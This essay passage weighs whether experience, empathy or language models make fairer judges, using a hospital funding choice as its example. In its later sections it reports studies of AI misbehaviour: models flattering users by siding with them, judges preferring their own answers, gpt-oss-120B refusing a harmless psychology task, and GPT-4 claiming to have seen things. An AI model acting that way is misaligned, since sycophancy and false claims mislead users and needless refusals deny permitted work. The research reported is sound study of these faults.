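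Mill would have consulted people who know both conditions. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues did something close to this with colostomies, openings in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. They compared people who had a colostomy with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did, and about as low as the public did. Both groups of patients had what Cath calls gold-standard knowledge of the condition, but they disagreed about how bad it was.

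Under Mill's test, the former patients' judgement should prevail because they had lived both with a colostomy and, more recently, without one. But their memories may be unreliable. In a later study by some of the same researchers, people who had received a kidney transplant remembered their lives before the operation as worse than they had said at the time. The chair's eleven patients have an advantage because they have to rely on memory only for what life was like without pain or deafness.

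### Less patience from those who coped

Knowing an experience better might still make a judge more caring, even if that knowledge fades. The woman with back pain would probably expect more sympathy from a chair who had had back pain himself, and much of the older research supports her. Ruttan and colleagues mention one study in which people who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and another in which people who had been abused as children were more likely to say they would step in if they saw a child being abused.

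They suspected that this sympathy might not extend to people who fail to cope. To find out, they went to a "polar plunge" in Chicago, where people jump into icy water. They had 54 participants read about Pat, who waits for his turn to jump, finds he can't bear the cold and goes home. Some participants, chosen at random, read the story before their own plunge, and the rest read it within a week afterwards. On a seven-point scale, those who hadn't yet jumped rated their compassion for Pat at 4.6 on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had. Those who had jumped also felt more contempt for him, with an average rating of 3.0 compared with 1.9.

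A second experiment, with 135 students, tested the possible explanation that the jumpers knew the water was less unpleasant than people feared. It used a very dull task, memorising nine-digit numbers for twenty minutes. The students judged an employee who had become too tired to finish the same task. Their willingness to rehire him averaged 5.0 among those who judged him straight after doing the task themselves, 4.4 among those who judged him a week later, and 4.7 among those who had not done it. The tired students were more lenient than those who had had a week to recover, although both groups knew as much about the task.

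The researchers also asked 227 people about an unemployed man who gives up looking for work and starts selling drugs. Compassion for him averaged 5.2 among people who were unemployed at the time, 4.8 among those who had never been unemployed and 4.4 among those who had been unemployed but now had jobs. People in the last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, which seemed to explain part of the difference.

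These last two studies are weaker evidence than they seem that experience makes people harsher than they would otherwise have been. Their main tests compared people who had got through the experience with both other groups combined, and the gap was largest with those still going through it. People also don't become unemployed at random. But the polar plunge study directly compared people before and after the plunge. A further study also made a direct comparison, and found that people who had come through a distressing event judged someone else's failure to endure it more harshly than people without the experience did. They judged someone who managed to endure it more favourably. Outsiders expected experienced people to be kinder judges of failure.

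The people with jobs may have been right that unemployment is easier to overcome than it seems to someone unemployed. But that group included only people who had found work again. Someone who has overcome a hardship knows that one person could do it, but may forget that others had less money or worse luck. Suppose a hospital board member had severe back pain for two years and recovered by forcing himself to exercise. He would know more about such pain than the chair does, but he might also be the first to question why the woman downstairs has stopped lifting her grandson.

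The evidence about people who are still in pain is mixed. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that people with these injuries scored lower than healthy people on perspective-taking and concern for others, and linked chronic pain to less willingness to help. A spinal injury changes much else in a person's life and nervous system, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to pain. By contrast, *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation* cites several studies in which patients with chronic pain showed more empathy for others' pain. Danziger's patients complicate the evidence further, because some of them had plenty of empathy for people in pain despite never having felt it themselves.

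### Moving one child up the list

After his hour with the woman, the chair badly wanted her treated, and he had met nobody from the hearing list. Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, put students in much the same position. The students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list. The researchers had asked some of them to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. Afterwards, every student could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

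In their other experiment, participants assigned two people to tasks, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Those whom the researchers had led to feel empathy for one of the two were more likely to favour that person. When asked, they agreed with the other participants that favouring someone was less fair and less moral. So they still knew what fairness required, and reminding them might not have helped.

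The experiment with Sheri compared people told to imagine her feelings with people told to stay objective, so it doesn't show how people respond without instructions. Researchers who later pooled many studies with such instructions found that asking people to stay objective reduces their concern for someone in distress, while asking them to imagine how the person feels doesn't significantly increase it. People seem to feel considerable concern without being prompted. If so, the woman's story could bias the chair even if he didn't try to empathize with her. Staying objective takes effort, and it may make him fairer.

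Nobody in the experiment heard from the other children, so the experiment shows only that empathy with one person out of many can make a judge partial. Hare's principle would lead us to expect this of someone who fully knows only one person's wishes. The experiment can't show how an ideal observer who took up every child's position equally would judge. Human judges could come a little closer to that position by hearing from one child in each group, though hearing from many children would soon exhaust them.

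People who are good at empathy in general may also feel it for a wider range of people. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups who had done a great deal for strangers with 176 members of the general population. The groups were 119 effective altruists, who try to give to whichever causes do the most good, and 65 people who had donated organs to strangers. The effective altruists said they gave away about 16 per cent of their income and the organ donors about 10 per cent, against less than 4 per cent in the comparison group.

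The effective altruists generally did better at reasoning and the organ donors at empathy. Each ability independently predicted more impartial and more effective helping, and people with both were often the most willing to help impartially. The study can't show that empathy made anyone impartial, since people who already care about strangers may practise feeling for them. But it is evidence against the idea that a judge has to suppress empathy to be fair. Law and colleagues measured people's capacity for empathy, while Batson's team directed people's empathy at one child. A chair with a large capacity for empathy might be moved by the woman's pain and then look for the man from the hearing list, because he can guess that the man would move him too.

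### Judges with daughters

Court judges have more training in fairness than students do, and their decisions have real consequences. In *Identifying Judicial Empathy* (2015), Adam Glynn and Maya Sen asked whether judges' family lives affect how they vote. They collected data on 224 US federal appeals court judges and about 2,500 of their votes in cases about gender issues, such as sex discrimination at work. Judges with at least one daughter voted in a feminist direction about 7 per cent more often than judges who had only sons. The effect seemed to come mainly from judges appointed by Republican presidents.

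Most American parents don't choose the sex of their children, so Glynn and Sen could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared judges with the same number of children, because parents with more children are more likely to have a daughter and may also differ in their politics. This design makes it fairly likely that the daughters caused the difference. Research on politicians is a reason for some caution, though. In 2008, Ebonya Washington reported a similar pattern among members of the US House of Representatives, but researchers who examined more recent Congresses didn't find it.

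A father can hear from his daughter for twenty years what it is like to be a woman, though he never experiences it himself. If the judges learned something from their daughters, they learned it by listening and watching, as Danziger's patients learned about pain. Most judges already knew women before they became fathers, so how much they heard, or how closely they listened, must have mattered.

The judges may instead have known all along how employers treated women, and only begun to care when it might happen to someone they loved. Or they may have wanted the law to favour people like their daughters, which would plainly be bias. A vote to uphold a woman's claim looks the same whether the judge had learned something, begun to care or become biased, so we can't tell which happened from the voting records alone.

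We also can't tell from the records which judges were biased. Having daughters may have made fathers partial to women, or it may have corrected a tendency to underrate women's claims that remained in fathers who had only sons. Both explanations fit a difference of 7 per cent equally well. To choose between them, we would have to know how the cases should have been decided. Philosophers imagined the ideal observer to answer that kind of question, and no survey of judges could settle it.

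## What language models learn from reports of experience

The chair then asks a language model his question. Its training text includes far more accounts of back pain and deafness than any nurse could hear in a career. As before, we assume the model has no experience of any kind, so it has never hurt, heard anything or felt tired. Some philosophers and AI researchers dispute this, and testing what models know about experience doesn't settle it. But if the assumption is right, everything the model can tell him about pain comes from what people have recorded.

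How much someone can learn from reports of an experience depends on how much of the experience people put into words. One way to find out is to study people who lack one of the senses.

### The colour of a banana

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind man could learn that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' piles was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

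Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. If they only remembered what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people find easiest to describe. The sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly agreed on the words, but their descriptions of the shape piles were long and varied. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Just over half said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while three quarters of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference was more accurate than sight on this question.

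Inference helps less with colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white. Blind people need somebody to tell them such facts, and perhaps few people do. In a reply to the animal study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed film subtitles and argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

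Bedny's group found a similar pattern in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021). Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, but not two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island. In a statement quoted in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concluded that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

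The chair needs both kinds of knowledge. He can work out that a man who can't follow conversations will dread parties. But he has to learn the colour of a banana from someone who knows, and the same may be true of how much worse chronic pain is than deafness.

### An archive without its authors

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the visitors could reconstruct from it. To study the same question with human text, they had three of OpenAI's GPT models rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or tastes are. They gave the models a written description of each item, such as the code that identifies a colour on a computer, and three examples of human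 ratings.

The best correlations with human judgements were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet. The models did best where the descriptions themselves reveal much about how similar two stimuli are. Somebody deaf from birth could tell that two sounds are about equally loud if their decibel levels are close, but the names "quinine" and "sugar" don't indicate how similar the two substances taste.

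The results for pitch are more impressive, because the models' ratings reproduced people's tendency to hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. But GPT-4 explained its ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned from books on music theory. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information text contains. If a model succeeds using text alone, the information must be in the text, but if it fails, a better model might still find it there.

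### Which features models match

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing ratings by thousands of people. Six of the features they tested concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movements of different body parts. The other seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, didn't refer directly to the senses or movement. When the researchers asked how much the models experienced each thing, they kept getting replies that the models had no biological body, so they asked about the experience of "human beings" instead.

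They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. GPT-4 did so on all seven features of the first kind, four of the six sensory features and two of the five movement features. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini did so on some features of the first kind but on none of the sensory or movement features.

These models were from 2023, and their successors have nearly closed the sensory gap. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 models' ratings of 751 nouns on 14 features with people's ratings. The table gives the correlations for five of the larger models and a small one. "Internal" covers emotion, thought, morality and whether something is good or bad, and "magnitude" covers space, time and quantity.

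| Model | Sensory | Movement | Internal | Social | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

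Between the two Gemma models, a roughly sevenfold increase in size raised the sensory score from zero to 0.70. Movement remains the weak point, although the movement score depends on a single question about self-motion. The best model averaged 0.76 over all 14 features. That is close to the limit set by disagreement among the human raters, which is reported as 0.89 in one part of the paper and 0.78 in another.

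The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on images as well as text improves its sensory knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had trained on images, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features connected with vision. In the similarity tests, however, GPT-4's lead over the other models was as large for pitch as for colour. Among the models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested, Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on sensory features, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which also handles images, scored 0.30. Adding sound doesn't guarantee an improvement either. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, images and audio, but *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that the older GPT-4 rated words in a more human-like way. These models differ in many other ways, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of images or sound.

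### When nobody names the feeling

In all these tests, the researchers chose the feature and the model supplied a number. Chlapanis and colleagues also let the models choose the features. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each one, a task psychologists had earlier given people. They then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and word association.

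Compared with people, the models gave far more word associations and mentioned far fewer emotions and internal states. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Yet the models could rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked directly. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside two of the Gemma models that track such features. So the models seem to have the information but not to use it as people do unless a question requires it.

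This could matter to the chair. If he asks a model what hearing loss involves, the answer may cover volume, hearing aids and lip-reading but leave out how tiring it is to follow speech all day. The model may give an excellent answer if he asks about tiredness, but he has to know to ask, and the people who wrote the hospital's questionnaire didn't. Listing four properties of a word like "justice" is very different from describing a patient's life, so the experiment gives him more reason to ask follow-up questions than to distrust the answers.

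### What a close match is evidence of

A close match between a model's ratings and people's doesn't by itself show that the model has experiential knowledge. A printed table of people's average ratings would match those averages perfectly, but it contains no knowledge of what red looks like. GPT-4's consonant ratings correlated with people's at 0.57, while the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.46, so using agreement to measure experience would imply that GPT-4 had more experience of the consonants than the people who had listened to them.

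People may also answer questions about colour without drawing on their own experience. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people connect colours with emotions much as other people do, and suggests that the connections come from language and general knowledge. If sighted people also learned to connect red with anger from how others talk, a model that agrees with them has only learned the same way of talking. Seeing colour may still have some effect. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

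Unlike a printed table, a model can answer questions that nobody has asked before. Marjieh and colleagues collected the human ratings for pitch and consonants themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised them. To match those ratings, the models had to extract information about hearing from their training data and apply it to new cases. The chair could use such information, just as he could use a good estimate from one of Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain.

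A model's wording is even weaker evidence of experience than its ratings. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind adults, sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects have. A blind participant reasoned that fairy-tale books are colourful because colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 justified its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", as people who have seen manuals do, though it had never seen one.

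In Cath's terms, the most a model could have is something like bronze-standard knowledge, which doesn't depend on having had a relevant experience. Blind people are in a better position because they have touched round things and can draw on that when someone describes a round object they have never touched. They have also been hungry, tired and hurt. A model without experience has nothing like this to draw on, so the success of blind people doesn't show that a model could do as well. The ratings show that on some questions it does, though in a different way.

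### Missing senses and missing sentences

More reports should help if a model makes mistakes because people haven't written enough about something, but if it makes them because it lacks a sense, it might keep making them however much people wrote.

Comparing blind people with models helps separate the two explanations for why blind people often don't know animals' colours. Many blind adults don't know that polar bears are white, but Hauptman and colleagues note that text-trained GPT-4 labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. GPT-4 can't see either, so the facts must be available in text, and blind people have presumably not come across enough of it. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the training text for GPT-3, an earlier model, would take a person 20,000 years to read.

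Text can also mislead, because people mention what is unusual and leave out what everybody knows. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), which Hauptman and colleagues discuss, reports that smaller models sometimes label bananas as green. The models make this mistake because writers seldom mention that bananas are yellow, while most sighted people avoid it by looking at bananas.

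Movement is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe their movements, or that understanding movement may require a body. Extra training on people's reports improved a model that had no body, which favours the first explanation. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words and tested it on others. The model's agreement with people about which words have similar links to the senses and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings for the senses also improved on movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35.

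Taste and smell improved least, with the correlation for taste rising only from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than the model's inability to taste. People give most words a score near zero for taste, so the ratings contain little for a model to learn from. Better data might close this gap too.

None of these failures clearly comes from the lack of a sense alone. Training on photographs doesn't settle the question, because a photograph is another kind of record, and if models have no experience, it doesn't give them the experience of seeing. Before she saw the tomato, Mary could have filled in most of these questionnaires without difficulty, so a model that lacks what she lacked in her room might never score lower for it.

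A model's lack of experience could still matter when there are no reports to learn from. If a new drug gives its first patient a strange buzzing in the teeth, another person can find out how unpleasant that is by taking it. A model's judgement would have to be based on someone's description of the buzzing, or on a guess from descriptions of other sensations. Many people have described chronic pain and deafness, so a model ought to do comparatively well on the chair's question.

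### From which sense to how bad

GPT-4 rated how much people experience different things through sensations inside the body, the category closest to pain. Its ratings agreed with individual people's almost as well as those people's ratings agreed with each other. But a model can correctly rate a migraine as something people feel inside the body without being able to judge how bad one is.

Ratings of words from unpleasant to pleasant come closer to what the chair needs, and GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. But that figure covers thousands of words, and a model can score highly by rating funerals as worse than picnics. The chair wants to compare two bad things, and a model could be poor at that without losing much of its score.

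Even a perfect correlation over painful conditions wouldn't be enough, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If treating four painful conditions would raise patients' well-being by 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and a model estimates the gains at 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30, the correlation is 1 but every estimate is a quarter too low. If the last condition is the chronic pain on the hospital's list, and the model correctly estimates the gain from restored hearing at 0.30, it will recommend the hearing programme. An unevenly ignorant chair made the same mistake with the same figures. A useful test would therefore compare the size of the model's estimates with patients' own ratings, one condition at a time.

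It would also matter whose reports the model had learned from. The training text mixes accounts by people in pain, people who have recovered, and people who are only imagining it, and these groups may disagree, as the colostomy patients did. Some people write only about their worst nights, while others have adapted and no longer mention them. People too ill or too tired to write will be missing. Adding more text wouldn't correct this if it came from the same people.

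The chair can test the model himself by describing each of the eleven patients with both conditions and asking it to predict which treatment that patient preferred. Eleven cases are too few to show much about its general accuracy, but if nearly all its mistakes favour hearing, he will know not to use it to break a tie.

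## Language models as impartial judges

If the model predicts the eleven patients' preferences well, the chair might be tempted to ask it how to vote. The model has no sister in pain and nothing to gain or lose from either programme. If reports can make up for its lack of experience, it may even seem a better judge than he is.

### An advisor with its user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software modelled on Firth's ideal observer. In their simplest example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she doesn't know what it is made of or whether the contents of the nearest bin are recycled. Without such facts, she often falls short of her own standards. The software would gather them and tell her where to throw the cup. It could also help officials choose between quarantine and milder measures in an epidemic.

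The advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but it wouldn't have to know everything. Firth couldn't specify which facts are morally relevant, because his observer's reactions were supposed to define what is moral. A user tells the advisor what she values, and it looks only for facts that bear on those values. A utilitarian and a Catholic may therefore get different advice about the same case, within limits that a panel of moral experts could set in advance, such as a ban on recommending theft.

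This makes the advisor much easier to build than an ideal observer, but it would correct only some kinds of partiality. If the chair means to weigh every patient equally but keeps favouring the woman he met, the advisor could point this out. But if he tells it that hearing matters most because he loves music, it will recommend the hearing programme. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make people rethink their principles sometimes. If the advisor keeps telling a utilitarian to give away half her income, she might settle on a third or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) proposes similar software for the role of Smith's spectator, on the grounds that it would have more information about the world than the spectator people imagine.

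Firth's observer also had to picture every experience vividly, whereas the advisor would only process information. Giubilini and Savulescu don't think this would be much of a loss. They argue that emotions mostly serve as shortcuts for calculations people have no time to make, and as signals that something in a situation matters, and that software could eventually do both jobs better. They concede that the advisor can't approve of anything if approval is a feeling, as Hume thought, and that people need emotions to act on what they judge right. The chair can do his own approving and voting. But he also wants to know how bad the pain is, and the advisor would depend on patients' reports for that, just as he does.

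### Four explanations of one answer

Neuman suggests that a model might judge impartially without anyone telling it what to value. A rich man behind Rawls's veil of ignorance tries to forget his wealth, but he still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A language model has no such life to forget, and it has learned from text about rich and poor, colonisers and colonised, so it might combine their standpoints, whereas Rawls removed them. Neuman offers this as a hypothesis, and would let models advise people but not decide for them.

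Suppose the model tells the chair to fund pain relief because fairness requires helping those who are worst off. Neuman gives four explanations of how a model might come to produce an impartial-looking answer like this:

- Abstraction: it reasons as Rawls's parties do, ignoring identity and protecting basic liberties and the worst off.
- Averaging: it produces a compromise among the positions in its training text.
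- Dominant discourse: it repeats the outlook of the institutions that produce most text, such as universities, law firms and newspapers.
- Alignment: its developers' later training rewarded the language of fairness and inclusion.

The chair would read the same paragraph in every case. But if the dominant-discourse explanation is right, he has heard from only a few professions. Averaging would be little better, because the training text doesn't represent people equally. Neuman points out that some people write far more than others, that some documents are repeated more often than others, and that outsiders wrote much of the text about marginalised groups.

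To tell the explanations apart, Neuman would change the identities involved and keep everything else the same. Researchers could give a model no identity, then tell it that it is rich or poor, then tell it that it doesn't know which it will be. They could invent peoples called the Orins, Belans and Taves, give each a size, an income and a state of health, and see whether the model's verdict changes when they substitute familiar labels such as Black and white. They could also describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the poorest, to see whether the model helps the group that is worst off in that society or the one that usually is. They could also compare models before and after the training that teaches them to be helpful and inoffensive.

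Neuman's abstract announces data of this kind, but Draft 2.0 of the paper contains none. Other researchers have run several of the tests.

### Swapped, veiled and invented identities

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 cases that each call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and wrote a version that mentioned neither. They measured the odds of a "yes" from GPT-4.1 and from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Mentioning race and gender changed the odds, in either direction, by a typical factor of about 4 for Qwen and 47 for GPT-4.1. Part of the change was systematic, with both models favouring Black people.

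The researchers next told the models to disregard race and gender. The table shows how far the answers under each instruction were, on average, from those the models gave when they didn't know race or gender. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
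| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Most of these instructions narrowed the gaps between groups, but all of them moved the answers further from the blind ones. People also have trouble setting aside what they know, so someone who knows how a match ended can't reliably say what he would have predicted beforehand.

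Unlike a person, a model can send a case, with race and gender removed, to a fresh copy of itself. When Christian and Mazor gave two models a blinded copy's answer, both mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the blind ones than under any of the instructions, and no longer significantly favoured any group. This method closely resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance and has the same limits. The copy keeps the preferences it acquired in training, just as a teacher who marks anonymous essays can still favour ornate prose. Removing race from the file also prevents the copy from noticing that doctors have been disbelieving black patients. Christian and Mazor accept that fairness sometimes requires knowing such facts.

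A veil also doesn't tell anyone which principle to apply behind it. Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, had four open models choose between societies without knowing whether they would be among the high or the low earners:

| Society | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 |

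All four models avoided A, although it has the highest average income if the two positions are equally likely. Phi-4 consistently chose D, which has the best worst case and would suit Rawls. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 tended towards B or C. Choosing B need not be a compromise, since it is the best option for one of Harsanyi's judges who thinks that each doubling of income benefits a person equally. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to put collective welfare ahead of equal shares. If these judgements are views from everywhere, they differ much as Rawls's and Harsanyi's views did.

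When Dong and colleagues added social mobility to the descriptions, Phi-4 chose the equal society with high mobility 100 times out of 100. But everyone in that society earns $40,000, so nobody gains by moving from the low group to the high one. A chooser who understood this could still have picked high mobility, but would have had no reason to prefer it. Together, the four models chose the equal society with high mobility 145 times, the one with moderate mobility 45 times and the one with low mobility never. They seem to have responded to the appeal of the phrase "high mobility" as well as to how the societies work.

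*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) offers better evidence for Neuman's alignment explanation. Models played a guessing game with two urns and had to decide whether to use another player's information. Probability theory gives the right answer, which doesn't depend on the player's identity. Models set the information aside more often when the description mentioned identity, most of all race. When they justified this, they cited a protected identity for some words but not for others that name the same or similar groups. They did so for the Spanish *indígena* but not the English "Indigenous", so they were applying a rule about vocabulary. The urn game is very different from a hospital decision, but the chair wouldn't want a model to discount a patient's account of her pain because the file mentions her race.

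*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a test in which psychologists assign people at random to one of two meaningless groups and ask them to divide resources. People tend to favour their own group anyway. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B often refused to do this task. When the groups were named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, it refused 14 per cent of the time, rising to 24 per cent when the prompt named the study. When an explicitly fictional coin toss had created the groups, naming the study lowered refusals from 19 to 10 per cent. Giving the model an agreeable or disagreeable personality cut refusals in the Klee and Kandinsky version to about 2 per cent. None of these changes affects what a fair division would be, so the refusals were probably not a principled objection to favouritism, although a researcher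 who saw only the refusals might have mistaken them for one.

### Taking sides without a stake

Neuman suspects that models look impartial partly because they have nothing to gain, but the teacher who loves ornament had nothing to gain either.

Christian and Mazor also wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash up. They always gave the models both sides' accounts in full and changed only which account they labelled as the user's. A judge who decided on the merits would give the same verdict either way. On average, labelling a position as the user's multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would support it by more than ten thousand, and the effect was even larger for Qwen. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour made it side against the user. A blinded copy helped here too, but less. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 per cent of the time when it favoured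 the user and 76 per cent when it didn't, which Christian and Mazor take as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly flattering the user. A seven-point gap is weak evidence for that. Both models are also well behind the current ones. Still, a chair who wants a fair answer would do well to describe both lists as a stranger would, without mentioning which staircase he took.

Models also seem to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the models who had written each answer unexpectedly reduced the effect by about 8 per cent, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

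A language model may favour its own answers because it repeats the same errors when judging, rather than out of anything like vanity. A model that wrongly rates a drug as safe will write that it is safe, and will then approve of an answer that agrees. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that about 90 per cent of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty over hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than it prefers an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability. A judge that passed might still be a poor choice for marking its own work, because it is likely to miss its own mistakes.

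Language models have no friends to protect, but they learn from people who do, and some of their partiality may come from this. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested models with questions about reporting wrongdoing. Like people, the models favoured reporting less when the wrongdoer was someone close.

Neuman adds that models may come to have stakes in what they judge. Developers are giving them memory, long-term goals and jobs in organisations. If the hospital told such a system to run its audiology department and make it grow, that goal could bias the system's advice on the hearing programme, even if it felt no ambition. The chair should therefore treat its advice as he would treat advice from the head of audiology.

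### Answering as somebody else

A judge who takes account of every position has to represent each of them accurately. The chair could ask a model to answer as a man who lost his hearing at sixty, then as a woman with back pain, and so on through the lists. Neuman distinguishes between how the model might copy the words such people use, match their average attitudes, or reproduce how they weigh one thing against another and disagree among themselves. Only the last would make the model a serious substitute for their viewpoints.

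Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people. Some people answered questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' impersonations of members resembled more. When the question was what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models' impersonations of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true for white people in 23 of 24 comparisons and for non-binary people in 16.

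In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision who regretted not being able to see the faces of people at the border. A sighted person might well expect a blind person to mention their blindness. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, where authors rarely mention their own identity, so the words "a blind person" often come from a writer who isn't blind. Majority groups are affected too, since white people seldom mention being white. When the models were given a typical name instead of a label for the group, their answers as black men and women came closer to what black men and women themselves wrote, but still differed from it.

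Wang and colleagues also found that models understate the variety within groups. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over less common ones. This would be a serious fault in the chair's case, because the model would answer for the woman who has signed since childhood and the man who lost his hearing at sixty as if they were the same person. The researchers compare such impersonation to experiments in which sighted people wear blindfolds to learn about blindness, and the chair's hour with earplugs would be another example.

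Those models date from 2023. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested survey respondents simulated by GPT-5.4 and still advises using them only with great caution. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Argyle and colleagues first showed that models could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, and others then found that the models misrepresent the variation within the population and its subgroups.

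Models do better when they know something about the individual. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three models Taiwanese voters' answers to some survey questions and had them predict each voter's answers to others. The models were right 52 per cent of the time, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical method trained on data from the same population. Their accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on attitudes to political parties to 23 per cent on Taiwan's sovereignty. Ku found that the conventional method also flattened people's answers, so this fault isn't unique to language models.

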